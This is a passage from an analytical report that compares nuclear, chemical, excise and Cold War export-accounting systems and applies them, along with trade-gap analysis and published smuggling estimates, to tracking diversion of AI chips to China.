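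*Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) puts the volume at about 900,000 reported transactions a year, about 500,000 of them transfers. The software pairs about 95% of domestic transfers but only 25% of foreign ones, and IAEA staff must evaluate the rest by hand. If one transfer in ten crossed a border (a share chosen only for illustration), the software would leave 22,500 domestic and 37,500 foreign transfers unpaired, so foreign transfers would make up more than 60% of those evaluated by hand.

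Most of these failures probably have ordinary causes, such as two plants using different codes for the same material or the receiver renaming a batch. At a workshop in 2016, officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, the European nuclear authority Euratom and the IAEA worked through typical problems using an imaginary country called Neptune. In one exercise, Neptune reported an export to a facility whose code belonged to a decommissioned plant. In another, it reported an export and learned two weeks later that the ship had broken down and returned with its cargo. Gilligan and colleagues conclude that inaccurate reports delay matching more than late ones do.

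Their main advice is that the receiver should first report the same batch name and weight as the shipper, even if its own scale shows a different weight, and then file a correction. This lets the software pair the two reports exactly. But a copied weight is not evidence of what arrived, so the correction matters as much as the receipt.

When a transfer stays unmatched, the IAEA lists it in a quarterly or half-yearly statement to the government concerned, which is supposed to ask the plant and reply. Some governments are slow to do this. Gilligan and colleagues object to transfers remaining open for "months, years, or even decades", and suggest that the IAEA pressure these governments by including unmatched transfers by country in its annual safeguards report. The IAEA also has inspectors, so it does not rely only on this correspondence.

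Some reports have no match because reporting rules differ between states. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must report transfers within set times, but nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily, according to *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014). A shipper in a nuclear-weapon state may report a transfer that the receiver does not, or the receiver may report one that the shipper does not. The IAEA then has only one of the two reports, although neither side has broken a rule.

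### The material balance and measurement error

The correction that a receiver files, called the shipper-receiver difference, is the weight the shipper declared minus the weight the receiver measured. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* lists it among the basic concepts of nuclear accounting. Suppose a shipper declares 10.00 kg of plutonium and the receiver measures 9.97 kg. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.02 kg, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.028 kg, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A difference of at least 0.03 kg in either direction would occur by chance about three times in ten, so this one is not a cause for concern.

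An analyst who judged each batch separately would miss a small shortfall that keeps repeating. If 100 batches in a row each arrive 0.03 kg short, the total shortfall is 3 kg, whereas random errors over 100 batches would typically add up to only about 0.28 kg. Either one of the scales is badly calibrated or somebody is taking plutonium.

The receiving plant then has to account for what it holds. Its material balance gives the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

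*MUF* = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

*PB* is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, *X* is everything added, *Y* is everything removed, and *PE* is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books. The plant has to measure *PE*, and that measurement becomes *PB* for the next period.

MUF is almost never exactly zero, since every term contains measurement error. Suppose a plant that reprocesses spent fuel handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and measurement errors give MUF a standard deviation of 1% of that, or 80 kg. If inspectors raise an alarm when MUF exceeds 132 kg, they will have a false alarm in about 5% of years. To have a 95% chance of detecting a theft, they would need the thief to take about 263 kg. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kg is enough for a bomb, so at such a plant it cannot rely on the annual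 balance alone and adds seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

Servers are much easier to account for. If the books list 64 and someone counts 63, either a server is missing or the count is wrong, and the serial numbers show which machine to look for. There is no statistical threshold that would let a smuggler keep taking one server a month unnoticed.

The nuclear material balance also continues for as long as the plant holds the material, whereas the earlier comparison of chip sales with receipts ends when the consignee signs. In the Keelung case, every delivery to Flying Tiger matched, but the company declared no removals and allegedly had none of its 66 servers left at the end of February 2026, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) would have been 66 servers.

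To find missing servers, somebody must physically count them. A nuclear plant that calculates its waste as whatever amount balances the books will always report zero material unaccounted for (MUF), which is meaningless. Similarly, a data centre that lists its servers from purchase records, without checking the racks, would never find one missing.

### Chemicals that weapons makers can use

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs a slower and coarser system. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes and trades in bulk. Every member state must declare its relevant chemicals and facilities each year, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For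 Schedules 2 and 3, each state adds up its imports and exports of each chemical over the calendar year and must declare the totals by the end of the following March.

The OPCW then compares the exporting country's total with the importing country's. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, explains in *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* that a transfer discrepancy occurs when these totals differ. Suppose one country declares exports of 400 tonnes to another, which declares imports of 330. The missing 70 tonnes may have been at sea on 31 December, or an importer may have used the wrong customs code, or somebody may have stolen them. Nobody can tell which from the totals. If a clerk in the importing country had also counted another 70-tonne delivery twice, the totals would agree and the OPCW would have no reason to ask about the missing 70 tonnes.

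The OPCW (2025) reports that states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals to one another for 2023. Of these, 807 involved quantities above the declaration threshold, and 567 of the 807 (70%) showed discrepancies. The discrepancies were widespread, involving 89 states.

The report does not give reasons for the discrepancies. One reason is that states count differently. The WTO notes that the convention's members have adopted decisions to harmonise how they report imports and exports, so that there are fewer discrepancies. Other obvious sources are shipments that leave in December and arrive in January, and diluted mixtures that one country counts and another ignores. Errors are also common in plants' declarations. In 108 of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended adding information to declarations, and on three occasions a declaration error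 led them to travel to a plant that was not subject to inspection. They recorded no "uncertainties" at any of the 200 sites, which is reassuring about the plants but does not explain the 567 transfers.

A 70% discrepancy rate makes the comparison nearly useless for identifying diverted shipments. Even if every diversion caused a discrepancy, an analyst would still have to examine 70% of all transfers.

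The same organisation gets far better results for Schedule 1 chemicals. States declared 29 transfers of these for 2023, and in 28 cases both the sender and the receiver had notified and declared the transfer. In the other case, only the receiver had. The reports cover single transfers, which are much easier to match than national totals, and reporting begins before the chemical moves. The US regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, require a firm to notify BIS at least 45 days before importing or exporting any quantity, and the US government passes the notice to the OPCW. The comparison with Schedule 3 chemicals is rough because the 29 transfers involved tightly controlled substances, while the Schedule 3 trade came to about 569,000 tonnes and involved 124 states.

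Annual reporting is also slow. A shipment from January 2023 might not appear in a declaration until the end of March 2024, almost 15 months later. Only 76 of the 102 states that submitted these declarations in 2024 met the deadline. The OPCW's Director-General reports on late filing to its Executive Council in papers such as the *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).

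When the OPCW's staff find a discrepancy, they write to the governments concerned and help them find the cause. The OPCW (2022) added guidance on this correspondence to its declarations handbook. National officials discussed good practice at an annual meeting in November 2024, attended by 200 people from 128 countries (OPCW, 2025). This process relies on governments wanting to correct their figures. Seven states also declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three countries outside the convention, which have no duty to declare the imports.

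### Untaxed goods in the European Union

European tax authorities match individual consignments of alcohol, tobacco and fuel. Excise duty on these goods is normally due when they go on sale, so producers and wholesalers can move them between approved warehouses without paying it first. Because diverting an untaxed lorry-load of spirits can be very profitable, traders have to record such movements in the Excise Movement and Control System, a computer network linking the member states' tax authorities.

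The sender files a draft electronic document before the goods leave. The tax authority checks it, gives it a unique reference code and sends it to the authority in the destination country, which informs the consignee. According to the trader guide of Revenue, the Irish tax authority, only a registered warehouse keeper or consignor with a movement guarantee can submit the draft, no more than seven days before dispatch. Only the consignee named in the document can file the report of receipt, using a digital certificate.

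*Council Directive (EU) 2020/262* (2019) requires the consignee to file that report without delay and within five working days of the end of the movement, unless the consignee can justify a delay to the authorities. The earlier *Council Directive 2008/118/EC* (2008) set the same limit. The report goes back to the sender through the two tax authorities and closes the movement. The EU therefore expects a report on an alcohol shipment sooner than Harithas would expect one on a GPU shipment.

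If no receipt arrives, the sender may have to pay the duty. EU excise law presumes that goods that never arrived went missing in the country of dispatch, which can charge the duty unless someone proves within four months that the movement ended properly. The guarantee covers this duty. The authorities do not have to show where the goods went or who took them. Because the sender's own money is at risk, it has good reason to choose a reliable haulier and to call a consignee that has not filed a receipt.

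The rules allow for ordinary differences. Spirits and fuel evaporate, and an EU regulation refers to a common threshold for losses due to the nature of the goods. Some countries let a trader split a consignment on the way, provided the total quantity stays the same and the authorities know where the split takes place. Forwarders also split shipments of AI chips, so a chip waybill would need a similar procedure for this.

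Fraud has nevertheless persisted, partly because gangs can reuse one document for several lorries. A gang sends a lorry of beer to an illegal buyer under a valid reference code. If officers stop it, the driver can show genuine papers. If they do not, the gang sends a second, identical lorry under the same code, and perhaps a third, before the journey time on the document runs out. The last lorry goes to the named warehouse, which files a truthful receipt, so the system contains one dispatch and one matching receipt. Investigators call the extra lorries mirror loads.

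A mirror load of AI servers would be harder to arrange than one of beer because officers could compare the servers' serial numbers with those on the document, whereas cans of beer are hard to tell apart. The extra servers would also be easier to trace to their source, because nearly all of them would contain GPUs from a single designer that has its own sales ledger, while beer comes from many breweries.

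A gang can also own the warehouse that receives the goods, or pay someone there to confirm a delivery that never took place. The Keelung and Earthmade cases exposed the same weakness. The rate of missing receipts does not measure this fraud, so tax investigators have to use other evidence, such as trading patterns in invoices, which researchers have used to identify fake firms.

When untaxed goods leave the EU, the authorities also routinely compare the excise document with the export declaration. This kind of check could have helped in Keelung. Another regulation on EUR-Lex specifies the messages the authorities exchange for it, including notices that goods are no longer going to leave.

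### Import and delivery certificates

BIS once ran a US receipt system for controlled technology. It dated from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which Western countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China. *Proposed Revisions to the Support Document Requirements of the Export Administration Regulations* (BIS, 2014) explains how the system's two certificates worked.

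The first document was the import certificate, in which a foreign buyer promised its own government that it would import the goods and not re-export or divert them without the government's permission. The government certified the form, the buyer posted it to the American exporter, and the exporter could not ship under its licence until the signed original arrived. In its final form, the requirement applied to orders above $50,000 for certain destinations.

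The delivery verification came after shipment, and only when the exporter's government asked for it. The buyer took proof of entry to its customs authority, which certified that the goods had arrived. The form then went to the exporter, who passed it to the licensing authority. Certification by a public official with no stake in the sale is stronger evidence of delivery than the recipient's own signature.

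The system had a procedure for the situation Singapore is now in. A US importer that knew the goods would not enter the United States, or was not sure, could ask for an import certificate with a "triangular transaction" stamp. This stamp, which has no equivalent on AI chip invoices, warned the exporting government that the buyer's country and the delivery country might differ.

COCOM disbanded in March 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, did not include the import and delivery certificates in its founding rules. Many member countries stopped asking their exporters for them. BIS kept the requirement for another two decades, then proposed to drop it because the import certificate did not state how the end user would use the goods and the delivery certificate gave less assurance than a pre-license check or a post-shipment verification. The process was also slow, because the form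 had to be mailed between the buyer, the foreign government and the exporter, and sometimes had to be translated at the end.

BIS received eight public comments, most of them favourable. One commenter argued that the certificate alerted a government to incoming sensitive goods and committed it to take responsibility for later exports. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2015) that the certificate only gave notice of a planned import, and that the exporter was responsible for complying with the rules for any later export. Nobody commented on dropping the delivery verification. Both requirements ended on 13 March 2015.

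BIS planned to replace the import certificate with a signed statement from the consignee and purchaser, but the final rule required that statement only for certain military equipment. For other goods, BIS can still ask for one case by case. About 21 US businesses still fill in the delivery form for foreign suppliers when importing goods into the US, which takes around 40 minutes each time, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Extends Import Delivery Proof for Key Goods* (2025).

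BIS was right that a customs stamp cannot show who uses a computer. A delivery certificate would not have revealed the diversion of the 27 Earthmade servers if, as prosecutors allege, they entered Malaysia and then left. But comparing the certificate with post-shipment verification is a little unfair, because verification requires an official to travel to the site, while the form takes less than an hour. A certificate could still have exposed goods that never reached the declared country. The delays that exporters complained about came largely from paper and post, so an electronic version would avoid most of them, provided the importing government agreed to take part.

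### Applying these systems to AI chips

The table compares the conditions under which each system works or worked.

| Goods | What the records count | Who trades | Role of the importing state | If nobody reports receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Batches, mostly by weight | Licensed facilities | Reports each receipt, though nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily | IAEA queries, with inspections available |
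| Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | Tonnes per year | Firms in up to 124 states | Declares annual imports | OPCW letters and assistance |
| EU excise goods | Single consignments | Registered traders | Forwards the receipt to the country of dispatch | Sender can owe the duty |
| Cold War technology | Single licensed orders | Exporters and their foreign buyers | Certified the planned import and, on request, the delivery | Licensing authority could query the exporter |
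| AI chips | GPUs and servers with serial numbers | A few makers and an unknown number of resellers | No general duty to confirm | No general penalty |

Of the five, AI chips have the best units for matching. Very few companies are at the top of the chip supply chain, so a regulator could get nearly complete sales records from them. The number of resellers further down is a problem, which the EU addresses for taxed goods by requiring registration. A trader that is not in the register cannot send or receive goods on which tax has not yet been paid. A similar rule for chips would cover the small surplus dealers that Harithas worries about, but it would also burden many honest dealers.

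Automatic matching depends heavily on common identifiers, as the nuclear figures show. If software pairs 95% of 10,000 chip consignments, an analyst has 500 left to examine by hand. If it pairs 25%, as for foreign nuclear transfers, 7,500 are left, and a hundred diversions would be hard to find among them. Chip sales mostly cross borders and pass through several companies' accounting systems, so the lower rate is more realistic without a shared format.

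The seller should therefore issue one reference number that everyone else repeats. The consignee should scan the machines' serial numbers itself and submit them under that reference, because a list copied from the seller would always match. The software can then use the reference to pair the two records and show any difference in the serial numbers.

A financial guarantee like the EU's would need to be very large to deter smugglers. Prosecutors put the illicit gain in the Keelung case at about $287,000 per server. If a smuggler loses a guarantee of *B* dollars per server whenever a receipt is missing, and a share *m* of diversions lack one, the expected loss per server is *mB*. With *m* at 90%, a guarantee of about $319,000 would cancel out the gain. With *m* at 10%, it would take $2.87 million, which is around ten times what Earthmade's owner allegedly paid for each of his H100 servers and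 more than any honest buyer would put up. A guarantee would work better if it were released only after a later count found the servers still in place, though this would tie up the buyer's capital for longer.

The importing state's cooperation is the hardest part to reproduce. EU members share a legal system and a computer network, and COCOM's members at least shared an adversary. Malaysia and Singapore have their own reasons to prevent smuggling, but they also want data centres, and no treaty requires either of them to confirm to the United States that chips have arrived. BIS could give them an incentive by counting prompt customs confirmation in a country's favour when it reviews licence applications.

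Such confirmations would help only if officials also acted on later information, such as the email about the Earthmade servers that a Malaysian official allegedly received. Under the old import certificate, re-exporting without permission broke a promise to the importing government, which gave that government its own reason to investigate. A delivery receipt without that promise would leave investigating to the United States.

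## Comparing national totals to find missing chips

Researchers and journalists rarely see a distributor's invoices or a data centre's receipts, but they can use trade statistics, which most countries compile from customs declarations and publish monthly. A server that crosses a border should appear in both the exporting country's figures and the importing country's, which economists call mirror trade statistics. The OPCW compares national totals for chemicals in the same way and finds discrepancies in 70% of the larger transfers, so a discrepancy alone is weak evidence that chips are missing.

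Outsiders can also compare the number of chips sold into a country with the number its known data centres hold.

### The trade gap and its ordinary causes

The raw trade gap is *X* − *M*, where *X* is what country A reports exporting to country B and *M* is what B reports importing from A. A positive gap means some imports are missing from B's figures, and a negative gap means exports are missing from A's.

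Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't. This makes imports look larger, which hides missing ones. Goods that leave in December may not be counted as imports until January. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone in B may count as exports to B in A's figures but not as imports in B's. Many countries also record imports by where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China from Malaysia can count as an import from Taiwan.

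Customs codes add another difference because two officials can classify the same GPU board differently. After correction, the gap is

*G* = *X* − *M*/(1 + *f*) − *T* − *E* − *C*

where *f* is freight and insurance as a share of the goods' value, and *T* is the value of goods in transit at the end of the year minus the value in transit at the start. *E* covers goods that passed through B without entering its import figures, and *C* covers goods that B recorded under another code.

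Suppose A reports exporting $1,000 million of servers to B, and B reports importing $714 million.

| Step | Change, $ million | Remaining gap, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | | 286 |
| Take 2% freight and insurance out of B's imports | +14 | 300 |
| Allow for goods in transit | −60 | 240 |
| Allow for goods that passed through B's free-trade zone | −160 | 80 |
| Allow for GPU boards that B recorded as computer parts | −50 | 30 |

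The corrections remove about 90% of the gap. The remaining $30 million would buy about 107 servers at the price Earthmade's owner allegedly paid, but it could also come from errors in the corrections. Smuggled servers are most likely to be among the $160 million of servers in the largest correction, which passed through the free-trade zone and went elsewhere. If half of those went to barred buyers, the corrected gap would still be $30 million, so it is a poor estimate of smuggling even when every correction is right.

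Analysts can seldom measure *C*, because countries use the same product codes only up to six digits, and no six-digit code covers AI chips alone. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data website OEC, uses code 854231 as a stand-in for AI chips. That code covers processors and controllers of all kinds, and world imports under it came to $304 billion in 2023. The broader heading for computers, 8471, includes laptops as well as AI servers.

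Trade statistics usually record chips inside finished machines under the machine's product code. This probably explains much of the gap between two figures in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The paper calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production, but official figures for 2023 show chip imports of only $40 billion, or 3% of the world total. It also notes that UN data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip sent from one to the other counts as an export.

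Where customs services publish weights, value per kilogram can distinguish some of the goods that share a code. A $280,000 server weighing 130 kg is worth about $2,150 per kilogram, while a $600 laptop weighing 2 kg is worth $300 per kilogram. A sudden rise in the code's average value per kilogram would suggest that the goods traded under it had begun to include AI servers, but it would not show who bought them.

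### Missing imports from Hong Kong

The best-known study of trade gaps, Fisman and Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2001), avoids most of these corrections. It compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product, and checked whether the gap was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes. Evasion should produce that pattern, because an importer saves more by hiding a heavily taxed product. Freight and shipping delays also create gaps, but there is little reason for those gaps to vary with the tax rate.

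Fisman and Wei found that a tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with 3% more evasion. In the 2001 version of their paper, which used data from 1998, they report that the effect was stronger at high tax rates. A product's gap also tended to be larger when closely related products were taxed less, which suggests that importers were relabelling goods as well as understating their value. This pattern was clearer in quantities than in values.

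One test for chips would compare controlled products with similar uncontrolled ones. If the gap between recorded exports and imports widened for AI servers after a new export rule, but not for ordinary servers on the same route, freight costs and shipping delays would be unlikely causes. The test is difficult because both kinds of server can fall under the same broad customs code.

The choice of route can also be informative. In *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2004) found that the share of China-bound goods travelling through Hong Kong was higher for products with higher Chinese tariffs. China charged the same tariff whichever way the goods came, so the detour offered no legal tax saving. They propose that evading the tariff was easier through Hong Kong. Hong Kong also had agents who specialised in processing and distribution, which is the usual explanation for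 indirect trade, and its trade came to 259% of its GDP in 1998, according to the published version of the paper.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, journalists and economists applied the method to sanctioned goods. European exporters declared that they were sending such goods to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and other neighbours of Russia, but those countries recorded fewer imports than the exporters had declared. One likely explanation is that lorries bound for Central Asia unloaded in Russia on the way. Goods that reached Kazakhstan first and then went on to Russia would leave no gap between European exports and Kazakh imports. The 27 Earthmade servers allegedly travelled through Malaysia, which would also have left no gap.

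### Servers that Malaysia did not record as exports

Comparing trade records further along the route can find such servers. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used for AI, compared Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Freight and insurance at 2% would explain about $75 million of the $3.2 billion difference.

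Exports are missing here, whereas imports were missing in the Hong Kong studies, and this difference fits the incentives. The Chinese importers that Fisman and Wei studied wanted to avoid Chinese taxes. An exporter of US-origin AI chips has more to hide in Malaysia, which since 2025 has required permits to export them or move them through the country. The importer in China has less reason to disguise the chips because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, although China later restricted imports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

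A recent seizure shows how an export could go unrecorded. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 30 servers worth about $12.2 million in the free-trade zone of the country's main airport, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another, and the paperwork described them as electric components. If they had got through, Malaysia might have recorded them under the wrong code, or not at all because they were only in transit. If the next country had recorded them correctly as servers from Malaysia, the gap would have grown by about $12.2 million.

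Epoch AI says only that the trade pattern is consistent with smuggling on this scale. Lawful transit through a free-trade zone could produce the same pattern. Some of the servers may also have contained H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until April 2025, or no restricted chips at all. At Earthmade's price, the whole $3.2 billion would have bought H100 servers containing about 91,000 GPUs. That is an upper limit for servers of that type and price, because it assumes that none of the trade was lawful.

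Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia have also grown quickly, from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. According to the article, Malaysia may have been building data centres or passing chips on to China. It also mentions that buyers were hurrying to get hardware before a US rule took effect, which could have inflated the March 2025 figure.

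Chips can also lawfully enter and leave Malaysia because servers are assembled there. Supermicro's new capacity in Johor, the state next to Singapore, can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled racks in Johor since 2023, according to TrendForce (2025). A GPU can therefore arrive as a component and leave in a finished rack, with a different customs code, a higher value and a legitimate buyer in a third country.

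### Chips imported and chips installed

The other comparison, between chips sold and chips in known data centres, shows a large gap at one company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company now on the US blacklist, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks holding about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, or 37% of the imports.

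The two numbers may cover different dates or sites, and some machines may have been in storage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows for anywhere from none to all of the other 50,000 GPUs having gone to China. Even so, the comparison is more useful to an investigator than the Malaysian trade gap, because there is a company to ask about those GPUs.

Repeating this for a whole country would require a complete list of data centres and their contents. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operating by November 2026, so GPUs bought for the others could be in warehouses. The same article cites Tom's Hardware's argument that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips in a building from its power consumption alone.

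Counting from the Chinese side is harder still. The Federal Reserve (2026) included only verified systems in its chart of China's AI computing capacity. It warns that the result is a lower bound because coverage is limited and information about China's infrastructure is scarce. If an analyst subtracted that capacity from an estimate of everything shipped to China, the remainder would include all chips in unverified data centres, including those bought legally.

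### Shipment and purchase records that mention chips

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched for individual transactions instead of working from totals. In September 2026, it published an analysis of Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records (C4ADS, 2026). It used the corporate records to trace Megaspeed's ownership. In the trade data, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is a little less than Earthmade's owner allegedly paid for one eight-GPU server.

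The government records show purchases by universities and research institutions. Contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026 listed at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). That is about $30,000 per chip. The chips were often a few lines in large orders covering many products and vendors, and the sellers were companies without credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Such a contract is good evidence that an institution was buying a restricted chip, but it may not show what route the chip took or when it entered China.

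C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. The university contracts cover only about six months, and C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents and trade data, so it missed servers listed under a vague model name or as electric components. The 50 shipments are those whose senders described the goods accurately enough for them to be identified. More careful smugglers may use other routes and send larger consignments, so scaling up the C4ADS totals would not reliably estimate all smuggling. The $13.4 million is about 0.4% of the gap in Malaysian and Chinese server trade.

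Shipment records identify the parties much better than national totals do. In *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), All Eyes on Wagner, a group of open-source investigators, used export data to find six shipments of A100 and H100 GPUs for two Chinese companies, worth only $642,060 in total. The group followed one trail from a Vietnamese company called Etron to a Chinese company with Etron in its name, a connection that national figures for trade between the two countries would not show.

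### Estimating the total number of smuggled chips

Since most smuggling leaves no public record, estimates of the total have to combine known cases with assumptions about the rest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Epoch puts a 90% chance on the true number being within that range. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

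Epoch made two estimates and combined them. One starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch used indictments and press investigations to list alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up 89% of the H100-equivalents. One is the US case against Supermicro employees, which involves $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other is Megaspeed's missing GPUs, at about 111,000. The evidence for both is incomplete. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million of servers reached China, though it also states that most of the servers went there.

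Epoch discounted the allegations for possible errors and then divided by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light. It put this detection rate at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. The calculation is easy to approximate by hand:

1. Count three-quarters of the Supermicro figure and half of the Megaspeed figure, the midpoints of what Epoch considers possible, and all of the smaller cases. This gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents.
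2. Multiply by 80%, Epoch's median for the accuracy of the reports, which leaves 153,000.
3. Divide by the detection rate. At 25% the total is 612,000, at 80% it is 191,000, and at 10% it is 1.53 million.

Epoch's simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain number, gives a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the hand calculation gives almost the same range. Figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced Epoch's choice of rate. Epoch argues that detection should be more common for chips than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

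The other estimate starts with sellers in China, who need to advertise. In 2024, reporters found 70 to 100 distributors offering restricted chips. Epoch multiplied its estimate of the number of vendors that year (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sold (204 to 12,000). With 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each, roughly the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, sales would be 117,000 chips. Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, so the total would be about 143,000. For 2025, it widened the range for the number of vendors and allowed for some very large ones between April and July, when the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips. For the two years together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

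Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrowed the range, because a very high draw from one seldom coincides with a very high draw from the other. The combined range may be too narrow, since some evidence appears in both estimates. Epoch notes that the servers reporters saw on sale in China may include some from the Supermicro case.

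In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Its announcement gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS (2025) based the estimate partly on 132 online listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated how much stock they had reported an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these figures patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise stock they do not have.

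Epoch's figure of 660,000 is almost five times as high, but it covers two years and measures computing capacity. The table, from Epoch's comparison, separates the years and units. The 2025 estimate in the middle row is by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Ranges are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
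| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2024, Epoch's median is only 24% higher than CNAS's when counted in chips. The difference is larger in H100-equivalents because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved fewer of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes more of the newer Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does. The agreement between the three estimates is limited evidence that they are right, since Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. Still, the lower end of Epoch's range for the two years, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is close to the 282,000 in public allegations. The true figure could be much lower than 290,000 only if there was less smuggling than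 the allegations suggest.

### From a route to a company

National totals are most useful for deciding where to look. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that US officials had drafted restrictions on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, and that trade data showed a surge in shipments to Malaysia (Bangkok Post, *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*). A rule BIS issued in November 2026 requires licences for Malaysia and four other countries and lets BIS add more destinations (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A trade gap is the right kind of evidence for choosing these destinations, though BIS may have relied on other information. The drawback is that honest buyers on the same route need licences too.

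National totals are not enough to act against a particular company. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Every import declaration lists an importer, but if it describes the goods only as "computers", customs officers cannot easily tell which importers bought AI servers. Two weeks earlier, Johari had said that investigators would need shipping manifests and customs declarations before accusing anyone of re-exporting chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

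For the missing $3.2 billion of exports, those documents may not exist in Malaysia, or may describe something other than servers. The matching import declarations are in China, which has no obvious reason to hand them over. Malaysian investigators would do better to start with the servers that entered Malaysia and ask each importer where those servers are now. They already have one starting point from Gigabyte's serial numbers. Gigabyte told reporters that the rack in Shanghai had gone to its Malaysian customer as a sample unit, and that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte therefore knows who the customer is, even though a single rack of 72 chips is too small to notice in the trade statistics.

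## Checking whether a buyer is a real business

Gigabyte's Malaysian customer had signed a promise not to resell its rack to restricted destinations. Such a promise offers little protection if the buyer exists only on paper, so before selling, a supplier can check whether the buyer has the history, money and premises that its order implies.

The main official checklist is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025). It lists eleven warning signs, which the table groups by what a seller would check.

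| What the seller checks | BIS's warning signs |
|---|---|
| Past purchases | The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022; or it received some and has bought far more since |
| Address | The customer gives only a home address, for more chips than one person could use; its address matches or resembles that of a blacklisted party; the end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company |
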